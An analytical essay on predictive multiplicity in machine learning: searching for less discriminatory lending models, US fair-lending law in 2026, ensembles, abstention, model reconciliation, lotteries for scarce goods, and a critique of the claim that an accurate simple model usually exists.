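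The third premise is safe for small improvements but not for large ones. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) work out how accurate a model has to be before removing its disparity necessarily reduces accuracy. In the earlier example of 500 men and 500 women, 80% of the men and 70% of the women repay. Perfect decisions would approve 50 more men than women, so 50 wrong decisions are enough to make the approval rates equal. Decisions with no gap can therefore be 95% accurate. A lender whose model is 75% accurate can't claim that a gap is mathematically unavoidable at that accuracy.

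That calculation assumes someone knows who will repay. Laufer and colleagues caution that there may be no reasonable model that can make those decisions. If repayment is noisy, a model that is 75% accurate can already be close to the best possible predictor, which leaves few equally accurate alternatives. Black and colleagues accept that a large reduction in disparity isn't guaranteed, but they think error rates in lending, hiring and housing are often high enough to allow one.

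The best evidence for the fourth premise comes from Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. It agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, which had significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for white ones. By trying different subsets of the input features and different training settings, the monitor found several models with smaller disparities. Even with the company's cooperation, this took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement. This would be much harder for a plaintiff if the lender didn't cooperate.

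Upstart and the monitor never agreed on the tolerance. The monitor calculated an uncertainty interval for the performance of Upstart's own model and treated any model inside it as equally good. Upstart said the alternative "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt the approach. Its objection is partly reasonable, because one of two models inside the same interval can be worse than the other. But Upstart had accepted its own model with the same uncertainty. A duty to search will keep producing this dispute unless regulators or courts settle how to set the tolerance.

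Under the proposal, a firm would need procedures for collecting or inferring applicants' demographic data, measuring disparities before and after release, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues would expect a firm to make any improvement that pays for itself, to follow practices that independent research supports, and to spend more when the disparity is larger.

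### How to search and when to stop

The simplest search is to train many models, discard those that aren't accurate enough and keep the one with the smallest disparity. Developers already compare many settings to find the most accurate model, so Black and colleagues think that measuring disparity too would take little extra work. A developer can also change what the model predicts. Models for selecting American tax returns to audit had smaller disparities when they predicted how much money an audit would recover rather than whether there was fraud.

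Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun search more systematically. According to Laufer and colleagues, the three use mixed-integer programming, as Marx and colleagues did to compute exact ambiguity. Their method searches for a linear classifier with a smaller disparity on a fixed data set, while limiting how often it approves people who would default and how often it refuses people who would repay. For models this simple, a search may be able to find the least discriminatory one on those data.

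Laufer and colleagues prove that, for decision rules in general, determining whether a less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, even for a firm that knows each type of applicant's chance of repaying. This means that no known method solves every such problem in a practical time as the number of types grows. The proof uses the subset sum problem, which involves picking numbers from a list that add up exactly to a target. Equalising approval rates is similar, because approving each type of applicant adds a fixed amount to each group's rate.

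Finding the smallest possible disparity exactly is computationally hard, but Laufer and colleagues also show that a firm with full knowledge of its applicant population can efficiently get within any chosen percentage of it. If courts ignored trivial improvements, firms could hardly use this difficulty as an excuse. Real firms have only a sample of applicants, however, so their main difficulty is statistical.

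Sceptics also object that a search never has to end, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues treat this as a problem of deciding when to stop. If training another model costs $c$ and the firm values each unit of reduced disparity at $b$, it should stop once the expected reduction from another model is below $c/b$. For example, if training costs $500 and the firm values a reduction of one percentage point at $5,000, it can stop when it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by less than 0.1 points.

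The firm can't know that expected reduction exactly, but the method of Hays and colleagues uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability. The firm could show this limit to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten.

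This kind of search takes little computation for the simple models that lenders often use. But the result covers only the training procedure that the firm repeats, and different features or another type of model might reduce the disparity much further. The firm also sets $b$ itself, so a firm that puts little value on reducing disparity can stop almost at once and still produce a valid certificate.

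### Models that look fairer only on the sample

A model can have a small gap in the test data by luck. With 500 men and 500 women, a measured gap of 10 points has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Picking the model with the smallest measured gap adds a bias, because that model's gap is likely to have been underestimated. If 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and their measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the smallest measured gap will be about 2.5 points on average. The model with that measured gap will still produce a gap of 10 points among new applicants. Models tested on the same people share much of their measurement error, so the bias is usually smaller in practice.

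Laufer and colleagues used the Adult data set, a standard collection of American census records, to test how much of the improvement holds up on new data. They trained up to 100 random forests on resampled data, chose the one with the smallest disparity on a separate evaluation set, and then measured its disparity among people not used in training or selection. They repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times. As they trained more forests, the chosen forest's average disparity among these new people fell, with no loss of performance, but it became less likely to be the forest with the smallest disparity among them. The search therefore worked on average, but a firm that reports the disparity it used for selection will tend to overstate the improvement and needs fresh data to measure it accurately.

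In court, there may be no fresh data left for testing a proposed model. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule a plaintiff could propose, which approves exactly those past applicants who repaid and everyone who has applied since the lender released its model. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. The lender can't demonstrate the problem with newer data either, because defaults take years to appear and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

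They conclude that to identify a less discriminatory alternative, a court has to look beyond measurements and ask whether the model can reasonably be expected to be as accurate, and significantly less discriminatory, on new people. Measured results are a fair guide when the two models are of the same type. The court should be more suspicious if a plaintiff offers a complex neural network to replace a simple regression, because a complex model can more easily fit chance patterns in a sample.

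A lender may choose between two models that look the same, and later applications may then show that the one it rejected has a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct by the data it had when it chose. The later data are worth including when the lender decides which model to use from now on.

### American law in December 2026

The federal agencies that Black and colleagues hoped would adopt their proposal have instead been moving away from disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had earlier encouraged lenders to search for less discriminatory models, proposed to remove it from Regulation B. That regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and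 had recognised an "effects test" since 1977.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The bureau reasons that the Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but, unlike the employment and housing statutes, does not mention effects. It also fears that lenders trying to avoid liability would consider race or sex when designing their policies. The bureau received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

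Opponents answer that Congress did intend an effects test. A 1976 Senate report said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, and the CFPB acknowledges that courts have the last word on what a statute means. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the rule on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second challenge. Both cases appear to be undecided.

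The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws untouched, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, and the Act covers mortgages, so mortgage lenders can still face them. Employers can too, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law. The rule matters most for other credit, such as personal loans.

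Even where the law allows a claim, federal agencies may choose not to bring it. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate impact enforcement in August. That leaves private plaintiffs and the states to bring claims. Leung (2026), who writes about compliance for lenders, says California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York still recognise disparate impact in state law. A lender that operates nationwide therefore still has a legal reason to look for a less discriminatory model, although no federal rule requires it to.

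### Written criteria and hidden preferences

A deployer can commit to its own rules for choosing a model, whatever the law requires. Black and colleagues (2022) propose that developers write down what they require of a model besides accuracy, and why, and consider only models that meet those requirements. They call this set of requirements a meta-rule. Their example for a lender requires over 95% accuracy, features drawn only from recent banking activity, and nearly equal shares of creditworthy applicants approved in each group.

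They advise developers to state the result they want, not a procedure they hope will produce it. A lender that wants a small racial gap should set a limit on the gap. If it only removes postcodes, other features may lead to the same predictions. Several models may still meet every requirement, and the lender then has to combine them or pick one at random.

A developer can also use the choice among tied models to hide a preference. A lender that wanted fewer female borrowers could pick model P and say truthfully that it was the most accurate of the three and did best in the new region. It wouldn't need to use sex as a feature. Black and colleagues warn that a developer could also look for a model that makes the same predictions but replaces controversial features with harmless-looking ones. This would make the model harder to criticise without reducing the disparity.

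Discrepancy limits how much a developer can hide by switching models. In the COMPAS data, switching to one nearly equally accurate linear model could change 17% of predictions. With two groups of equal size, changing 17% of decisions could in theory move the gap between their approval rates by up to 34 percentage points. A good accuracy score is therefore weak evidence of a developer's motives.

Written criteria prevent this only if the developer commits to them before seeing the results. Each of the three models in the table ranks first under some defensible set of weights, so someone who has seen the table can pick a model and then choose weights that justify it. A dated record of the criteria, kept with the results for every model trained, would make that much harder.

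Under the 2024 proposal, a lender's records could be used as evidence against it if they show that it found and rejected a fairer model. The lender would then have to show why it needed the model it chose. On its own, this rule would give lenders a reason not to look for fairer models, so Black and colleagues would also presume that a firm with no search process has failed in its duty.

Choosing the model with the smallest racial gap also expresses a preference, which some people regard as discrimination. Black and colleagues reply that a developer who compares models this way doesn't decide any individual's case by race, the practice the Supreme Court objected to when it struck down affirmative action in university admissions in 2023. They concede that training a model to equalise approval rates may raise legal concerns. Their defence is therefore stronger for choosing among models already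 trained than for some more efficient ways of reducing a gap.

The change to Regulation B makes hidden preferences harder to challenge. In a disparate-impact claim, the woman refused by model P could rely on the approval rates and the existence of model Q, without having to prove a motive. Using a neutral feature as a stand-in for sex still counts as intentional discrimination under the new rule. But a lender that prefers P to Q may have used no such feature and left no record of its reasons, so an investigator would probably find no direct evidence of intent.

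## Combining models, abstaining and drawing lots

Instead of choosing one of several good models, a lender can combine their predictions, leave a case to a person when the models conflict, correct the models until they nearly agree, or decide some cases at random. Each procedure has drawbacks that a single model doesn't have, and some hide the disagreement without resolving it.

### Averaging and voting

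An ensemble combines the predictions of several models into one. A lender can average the predicted risks and compare the result with its cut-off, or it can turn each risk into a yes or no and take a majority vote. These methods can give different answers. Suppose three models predict an applicant's risk of default as 28%, 29% and 36%, and the lender refuses anyone above 30%. The lender would refuse her if it averaged the risks, because the mean is 31%, but would approve her by majority vote, because two of the three risks are below 30%.

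Ensembles usually make decisions more repeatable. Suppose each model that a training procedure can return has a 60% chance of approving some applicant. Two single models then disagree about her 48% of the time. A majority of 101 such models approves her about 98% of the time, so two ensembles of that size disagree about 4% of the time. But if the chance is 52%, the two ensembles still disagree about 45% of the time, and at 50% they disagree as often as two single models. Cooper and colleagues point out that voting can't help people about whom the models split evenly.

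*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) adds a significance test for close votes. The ensemble gives the leading answer only if its margin would be unlikely to arise by chance were both answers equally probable. Otherwise it abstains. At the usual 5% level, at least nine of ten models must agree, or 15 of 20. An ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. With the test at this level, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving a different answer from the one that most models from the same procedure would give.

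They tried this on seven data sets, mostly about credit and medicine, with neural networks that differed only in their random seed. Among 24 single networks, at least two disagreed on 57% of the cases in a small German credit data set and on 4–10% of the cases in the others. No two ensembles of ten or more networks gave conflicting answers. Ensembles of ten abstained on 29% of the German cases and 3–6% of the others, and ensembles of 20 abstained on 17% and 1–4%. Voting had little effect on accuracy. In a related test, where the networks differed by one training case, a vote among 20 changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points.

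This test shows which answer is more common, but not whether a large majority of models give it. If 1,000 models split 550 to 450 about an applicant, the margin is highly significant, so the ensemble answers, and another ensemble of 1,000 would very probably give the same answer. Yet 45% of the models give the opposite answer, and the applicant's self-consistency is only about 0.50. A deployer who thinks such a decision is arbitrary needs a rule based on the size of the majority.

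### Abstaining when models conflict

Cooper and colleagues use such a rule:

1. Draw 101 new training sets from the original one, with replacement, and train a model on each.
2. Run all 101 models on a person's file and calculate her self-consistency, the chance that two of them agree about her.
3. If it reaches a chosen threshold, give the majority's prediction.
4. Otherwise abstain.

They set the threshold at 0.75 in their experiments but say the right level depends on the task. At 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. With random forests on the COMPAS data, the models don't reach that agreement for almost half of the people, so a court would have to decide those cases without a prediction.

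The models tend to be wrong more often on the cases where the ensemble abstains. On the Adult census data, which is used to predict whether a person has a high income, a single random forest had an average error of 17%. The abstaining ensemble had an error of 8% on the cases it decided, and its error would have been close to 40% on the rest.

To reduce the number of abstentions, Cooper and colleagues also built a two-layer version, in which each of the 101 voters is an ensemble. It abstained less often, but its error on the cases it decided rose to 14%. Part of the drop in abstentions occurs because ensembles hide disagreement among the single models. By the earlier arithmetic, if 60% of single models would approve an applicant, two ensembles of 101 models agree about her 96% of the time. That is well above the threshold for making a decision, although 40% of the single models would still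 refuse her.

After averaging over many models and abstaining, Cooper and colleagues found only small differences in error rates between demographic groups on almost every standard data set, without using any method designed to reduce them. They suspect that many published disparities come from testing only a few models. But their error rates for the ensembles leave out everyone for whom the ensemble abstained, and on the Adult data these people were disproportionately men. Lower error also doesn't guarantee a smaller gap. For mortgage applications in New York, the rate of false negatives (wrong "no" predictions) fell from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points.

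Whether abstention improves decisions overall depends on how accurately the remaining cases are decided. Cooper and colleagues leave these cases to "non-ML decision processes" and don't test how well those work. Suppose an ensemble abstains on 250 of 1,000 cases and gets 8% of the other 750 wrong, which is 60 errors. If a human reviewer gets 40% of the 250 wrong, that adds 100 errors, and the total error rate is 16%, barely better than the single model's 17%. The total falls to 13.5% if the reviewer gets 30% wrong and rises to 18.5% if the reviewer gets half wrong, as random guessing would.

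Human reviewers can be arbitrary too. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, note that judges often disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions about similar ones. Social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes of this inconsistency on marginalised groups. A reviewer is most likely to help if she can get information that the models lacked. For example, a loan officer can ask for recent payslips, and a doctor can order a second scan when several networks disagree about the first. If the reviewer sees only the file the models used, there is little reason to expect her to do much better than they did, especially when the problem is noisy.

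### Using disagreement to correct the models

Disagreement can also show where a model is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that two models can't be equally accurate, substantially different and impossible to improve all at once. Nobody can observe an individual's risk, because she either defaults or doesn't, but anyone with enough data can measure how often a large group defaults. Their argument uses this fact:

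1. Find everyone for whom the two models' predicted risks differ by more than some amount $\epsilon$. Suppose they are a share $\alpha$ of the population.
2. Split these people by which model gives the higher risk. At least one of the two groups contains half of them or more.
3. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$, so the actual rate can't be close to both. At least one average is wrong by $\epsilon/2$ or more.
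4. If the group is large enough, fresh data will show which model is wrong.
5. Shift that model's predictions for the whole group by $\Delta$, the difference between the actual rate and its average prediction. If the group is a share $\mu$ of the population, the model's mean squared error falls by exactly $\mu\Delta^2$.
6. Repeat until the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ for fewer than a share $\alpha$ of people.

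The process has to end, because every correction lowers a model's squared error by at least a fixed amount and the error can't fall below zero.

Suppose a lender tests models A and B on 10,000 past applicants whose records it didn't use in training. The predictions differ by more than five percentage points for 2,000 of them. Model B predicts the higher risk for 1,200 of these, with an average of 35% against model A's 27%. The actual default rate in this group was 33% (396 of 1,200), with a margin of error of about 2.7 points. This is consistent with model B's average but not with model A's. The lender adds six points to model A's predictions for the group, which reduces that model's mean squared error by $0.12 \times 0.06^2 = 0.00043$.

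For the other 800 people, model A's average is 30%, model B's is 22% and the actual rate is 29%. This time model B is wrong, so the lender raises its predictions by seven points. Both models are now more accurate, and the average gap between them has shrunk from eight points to two points in the larger group and one in the smaller.

The applicant who had a 28% risk under model A and a 34% risk under model B belongs to the larger group. Model A now also gives 34%, so both models would refuse her. She can no longer cite model A as an equally accurate model that would have approved her.

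According to Roth and colleagues, researchers still find so many conflicting models (predictive multiplicity) because developers stay within one class, such as linear models or small trees, and a corrected model usually falls outside its original class. To use the corrected model A, the lender also has to run model B, because the correction applies only where the two disagreed. Correction would therefore turn one simple model into two models and a list of exceptions.

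The guarantee also needs a lot of data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of fresh cases that suffices grows as $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$. If the lender wants the models to differ by more than five points for at most 10% of people, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.05 and the formula gives about 3 million cases. For a difference of more than one point for at most 2% of people, it gives 10 billion. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. These are worst-case figures and a real lender may need far fewer cases, but few lenders could have enough data to rely on the guarantee when the tolerances are small.

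The models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, who gains nothing from the models' agreement about almost everyone else. They reply that such cases are rare enough for the deployer to send them to a panel of experts or give each person the more favourable prediction. They also describe a "contestable" model that comes with reserved data. Anyone can challenge it by naming a group for which its average prediction seems wrong, and if the group is large and the data support the challenge, the model is changed. To contest her own prediction, an applicant would have to find a large group of people for whom the model makes the same kind of mistake.

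### Three ways to make good models agree

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) turns this into a practical method and adds two others. All three use validation data, which are labelled cases not used for training or testing.

Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that disagree most. It takes the larger of the two groups on which they differ, finds which model has the higher squared error there, and shifts that model's predictions. Unlike the correction by Roth and colleagues, this one moves predictions partly toward the actual outcomes and partly toward the average prediction of all the models. Suppose model A's average for a group is 27%, the actual rate is 33% and the average across all models is 30%. With equal weights, the correction is 4.5 points, halfway between the six-point gap to the actual rate and the three-point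 gap to the average across models, so model A's average rises to 31.5%. The method keeps a correction only if it reduces the model's error on the validation data by at least a set amount.

Local patching adjusts one model's prediction for one new person at a time. It finds the most similar people in the validation data, and if the model's errors for them mostly go in the same direction, it shifts the new person's prediction the other way. Outlier correction changes the data instead. If someone's recorded outcome strongly contradicts the average prediction, the method reverses the label in the training data, or replaces it with the average prediction in the validation data.

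Haghighat and colleagues trained models of five types, kept the best 25 for each data set and tested the methods alone and together. They counted two models as disagreeing about a person if their predicted risks differed by more than five points. The table gives percentage changes compared with averaging the 25 uncorrected models. The last two data sets come from American census surveys and are used to predict whether people had moved home and how long they travelled to work.

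| Data set | Disagreement, local patching | Disagreement, pairwise reconciliation | Disagreement, all three methods | Accuracy, pairwise reconciliation | Accuracy, all three methods | Accuracy, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −40.0% | −99.7% | −98.8% | +0.3% | +0.3% | +0.4% |
| COMPAS | −18.9% | −99.8% | −99.0% | −0.7% | −0.7% | +0.4% |
| Moving home | −20.8% | −90.5% | −87.7% | +1.0% | +0.9% | −0.1% |
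| Travel time | −21.9% | −96.1% | −95.6% | +2.6% | +2.4% | +2.6% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. Outlier correction alone did not reliably reduce disagreement, and when it was added to pairwise reconciliation, disagreement fell by only 57–67%. But on three of the four data sets, the model that had been most accurate on the validation data was at least as accurate on the test data as any corrected version. A deployer who wanted only accuracy could have used that model uncorrected.

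Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions, which would avoid running 25 models and their corrections. The imitation would not be exact, though, and two models trained this way might again give different predictions for some people.

### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They compare a world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain with one in which God picked the rainy days at random before time began. In the second world, each day's chance of rain is either 0% or 100%, but no record of past weather could distinguish the two worlds. Two forecasters who both say 50% every day agree with each other, but in the second world both are wrong every day.

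The same is true of the applicant whom both models now put at 34%. About 33% of her group in the data defaulted, but half of the group could have a risk of 10% and the other half 56%, and the calculation doesn't show which half she belongs to. A third model might separate them, but the process stops when the available models agree, and they may agree long before they are right.

Agreement between models is better evidence when nobody has adjusted them to agree. If two teams build models from different data and both put an applicant's risk at 34%, each result gives some support to the other. Once a developer has adjusted one model to remove its differences from the other, their agreement adds nothing. The evidence for the corrected predictions is their fit to outcomes the developer didn't use for training. In Haghighat and colleagues' version of the correction, even that support is partial,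 because the method also pulls models towards the group average, which may be wrong.

A bias that all the models share produces no disagreement, so reconciliation can't detect it. Haghighat and colleagues checked for such biases by comparing each person's prediction with the outcomes of the 30 most similar people. Pairwise reconciliation reduced the average difference by only 1–5%, and local patching by 6–14%. But overconfident predictions can do better on this measure. If 30% of the similar people defaulted, a prediction of 30% differs from their outcomes by 0.42 on average, while a prediction of 0% differs by only 0.30. Plain majority voting reduced the difference by 24% on the Adult data while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, so a smaller difference doesn't show that the predicted risks are closer to the real ones.

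Outlier correction carries a more serious risk when the problem is noisy. Among 1,000 borrowers who each have a 10% chance of default, about 100 will default. No model could have predicted which ones, but their labels are correct. If a developer reversed the label of every defaulter whose predicted risk was below 15%, the retrained models might agree more closely than before, but they would all wrongly learn that such borrowers never default.

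### Lotteries for scarce goods

A deployer can also accept that the models conflict and use chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue for this when more people deserve a good than can have it, as with donor kidneys, job interviews or places in a training programme. They rely on the philosopher John Broome, who says that a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she get it, because of her need or merit, for example. Their case runs as follows:

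1. When claims are equal and the good can't be divided, fairness requires equal chances.
2. It is implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should have no chance at all.
3. Giving the good to whoever scores highest leaves everyone else with no chance, however close their scores.
4. The fair procedure is therefore a lottery in which a stronger claim brings a better chance.

A kidney patient with a 49% chance of surviving after a transplant would then have nearly the same chance of getting the organ as one with 51%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery can be very unfair when one claim is much stronger than the other. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, the second might get it.

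Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, the 125 with the strongest claims get places outright. A weighted draw among the next 250 people fills the other 125 places. This avoids Hooker's case but only partly follows the principle, since the remaining 625 people have no chance even if they have some claim.

Their second argument is that scores are only estimates, so choosing strictly by score treats small differences as if they were certain. If several decision-makers choose this way using the same model, they all reject the same people. In simulations with at least three decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by more than 20% under a partial lottery that reduced the expected benefit by 2%.

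One test of the partial lottery's effect on the accuracy of selection used records of unemployed people in Switzerland. It treated people as having a stronger claim to job-search help the longer they would stay unemployed without it. Of the quarter with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% did remain unemployed for at least a year. Selecting people by partial lottery instead lowered this share by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 31 of the 3,900 people selected.

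In another version, Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 models ranked in the top quarter got a place. A draw filled the remaining places from among the people whom at least one model had ranked there, and each person's chance depended on how many models had done so.

| Model type | Places settled by the draw | People in the draw | Long-term unemployed among those selected, no lottery | With the lottery |
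|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 7% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 15% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 39% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

The losses are small because the lottery mainly affects people whom the models can't rank reliably. Picking a random model for each person, without first separating out the clear cases, causes larger losses. When Haghighat and colleagues tried this as a baseline, accuracy was 1–4% lower than with averaging.

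Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from the argument, because a court has to judge each defendant on his own case and not in comparison with others. The argument also doesn't clearly apply to a loan applicant if the lender can approve everyone whose risk is low, since she isn't competing for a limited number of loans.

Public opinion is a further obstacle. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed lay people about how to handle conflicting models. Respondents thought that multiplicity made the outcomes less fair, but not that it made using a model inappropriate. They strongly opposed both randomising the outcomes and using a single model as if the others didn't exist. An unpopular procedure can still be fair, so these findings don't refute the case for lotteries. But deployers should expect to have to defend either introducing a lottery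 or continuing to use a single model.

### Sixty equally useful selections

The employer with 10 openings and 25 qualified applicants is a case of what Jain and colleagues, in their 2025 study, call allocation multiplicity. It also occurs when some applicants are unqualified. Suppose ten people apply for five places and six are qualified, though nobody knows which six. Two good models each pick a different five, and each selection turns out to include four qualified people and one unqualified person. The number of selections with this result is

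$$\binom{6}{4}\binom{4}{1} = 15 \times 4 = 60.$$

Each qualified person appears in 40 of the 60 selections and each unqualified person in 15, so everyone appears in some of them. The two models produce only two of the 60. If 50 of 100 applicants are qualified and 21 of the 25 places go to qualified people, there are about $2 \times 10^{19}$ equally useful selections.

To compare models with this larger set, Jain and colleagues simulated admission to a hospital programme for high-risk patients, using a partly synthetic version of real hospital records. In one setting, 1,000 patients competed for 250 places, and the 32% who would have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year counted as qualified. The team generated near-tied models by changing the features, resampling the training data, reordering the data during training, and altering the weights of trained networks. Each method produced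 roughly 1,000 models or more, but only 54 to 997 different selections. About 87% of the selected patients were qualified, and more than $10^{130}$ possible selections would have done equally well.

Two of the models' selections also gave a patient the same result 95–99% of the time, compared with 80% for two drawn at random from the full set of equally useful selections. Depending on the method, 15–30% of qualified patients were in none of the models' selections. Averaging the models didn't help, since the averaged predictions favoured older patients more than a random equally useful selection would.

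The team also compared how ill the selected Black and white patients were. A ratio above 1 means the selected Black patients had more chronic illnesses than the selected white patients, which suggests they had to be sicker to be selected. The lowest ratio in any model's selection was 1.12, but an equally useful selection existed with a ratio of 0.86. A hospital that searched only among these models for a less discriminatory alternative would have missed that selection.

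However, the hospital couldn't have chosen that selection, because finding it requires knowing in advance who will be ill. In the example with ten applicants, someone who knew which six were qualified could draw one of the 60 selections at random. Without that knowledge, a random choice of five people would include three qualified ones on average instead of four. The gap between the models' selections and the full set therefore reflects both how much the hospital doesn't know about its patients and how narrowly it searched for models.

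Jain and colleagues recommend collecting better information about patients, improving the search for models and using lotteries. In support of lotteries, they report that the selection with the best predicted scores and the one ranked 10,000th differed in usefulness by less than one percentage point on average. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the top 10,000 selections may differ only in a few borderline patients. There are already 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 patients nearest the cut-off. A lottery among the top selections would give those borderline patients a chance, but it would not help the qualified patients whom every model ranks far down the list.

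## The argument that an accurate simple model usually exists

A deployer with many equally good models might want one that people can follow. Researchers have long disagreed about whether choosing such a model reduces accuracy. Breiman thought it did. His 2001 article, which named the Rashomon effect, also described a "conflict between simplicity and accuracy". He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Random forests, which he invented, predicted better, but nobody can follow how the votes of fifty trees combine to produce a prediction.

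Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed in a published comment. On one data set, all his models with between 27 and 36 features had done equally well in testing, and his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin argues that it is the norm, and that Breiman's own Rashomon effect explains why:

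1. For many data sets, a great many different models are about equally accurate.
2. If there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple.
3. For those data sets, a deployer can therefore have a simple model without losing accuracy.

Earlier sections gave plenty of evidence for the first premise. The second is harder to establish.

### The theorem

Semenova, Rudin and Parr tried to prove a version of the second premise. They compare a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. The complex class might be all decision trees up to ten levels deep, and the simpler one all trees with at most seven leaves (end points). The distance between two models is a measure of how much their predictions differ. The proof has five steps:

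1. Take the Rashomon set of the complex class, with tolerance $\varepsilon$.
2. Assume that every model in this set has a simple model within a distance $\delta$.
3. Pick as many models from the set as possible, all more than $2\delta$ apart. The largest possible number is the packing number, $B$.
4. Each of these $B$ models has a simple neighbour within $\delta$. No two of them can share a neighbour, because they would then be at most $2\delta$ apart.
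5. There are therefore at least $B$ different simple models close to the set.

Rudin and colleagues draw the Rashomon set as a region containing dots, which represent the simple models. Each circle of radius $\delta$ packed into the region contains at least one dot. A larger region fits more circles, so it contains more simple models.

According to the theorem, all $B$ simple models are in the Rashomon set, but the proof doesn't show this. In the picture, a circle centred near the edge of the patch sticks out of it, so the circle's dot may lie outside the patch. The theorem also assumes that moving a distance $\delta$ changes a model's error by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$, but this guarantees only that each simple neighbour's error is within $\varepsilon + K\delta$ of the best.

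A toy example shows the difference. Suppose a lender knows nothing about its applicants and predicts the same risk of default for everyone, so that a model is a single number. The complex class contains every number from 0% to 100%. The simple class contains only multiples of 5%, so $\delta$ is 2.5 points. If 34% of past applicants defaulted, a model that predicts $c$ has a mean squared error exactly $(c - 0.34)^2$ above the best. With a tolerance of 0.0064, the Rashomon set runs from 26% to 42%, which has room for four models more than five points apart:

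| Complex model | Nearest simple model | Simple model's error above the best | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.0% | 25% | 0.0081 | no |
| 31.2% | 30% | 0.0016 | yes |
| 36.4% | 35% | 0.0001 | yes |
| 41.6% | 40% | 0.0036 | yes |

By the theorem, the set should contain four simple models, but it contains only three. The result holds if we accept a wider tolerance for the simple models, though this can make the guarantee much weaker. Here $K$ is 2, so the guaranteed limit is 0.0564, which would allow any prediction from about 10% to 58%.

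### Whether the closeness assumption already contains the conclusion

In the toy example, the best complex model is 34%. A nearby simple model, 35%, is almost as accurate, and would be even if the Rashomon set were tiny. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove separately that a simple model close enough to the best complex one is always in the Rashomon set. Closeness alone therefore guarantees one accurate simple model, and the size of the set affects only how many there are.

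For yes/no predictions, a natural measure of the distance between two models is the share of cases on which they disagree. Their error rates can't differ by more than that share. To guarantee that a simple model's error rate is within one percentage point of the best complex model's, someone would have to assume that the two models make the same decision for 99% of people. Anyone who doubts that a simple model can be accurate will also doubt this assumption.

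Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that trees can approximate any function, that small trees approximate larger ones, and that any boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to one deeper tree. But none of this limits how large the tree has to be. Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite a bound on the error of approximating a smooth function of $d$ features with $N$ constant pieces on a fixed grid. The bound shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$, so with the 23 features in the FICO data, halving it takes about 8.4 million ($2^{23}$) times as many pieces. This is a worst case, and real credit data are probably far more regular. But if so, small trees do well because the data are regular, and the theorem doesn't explain why they are.

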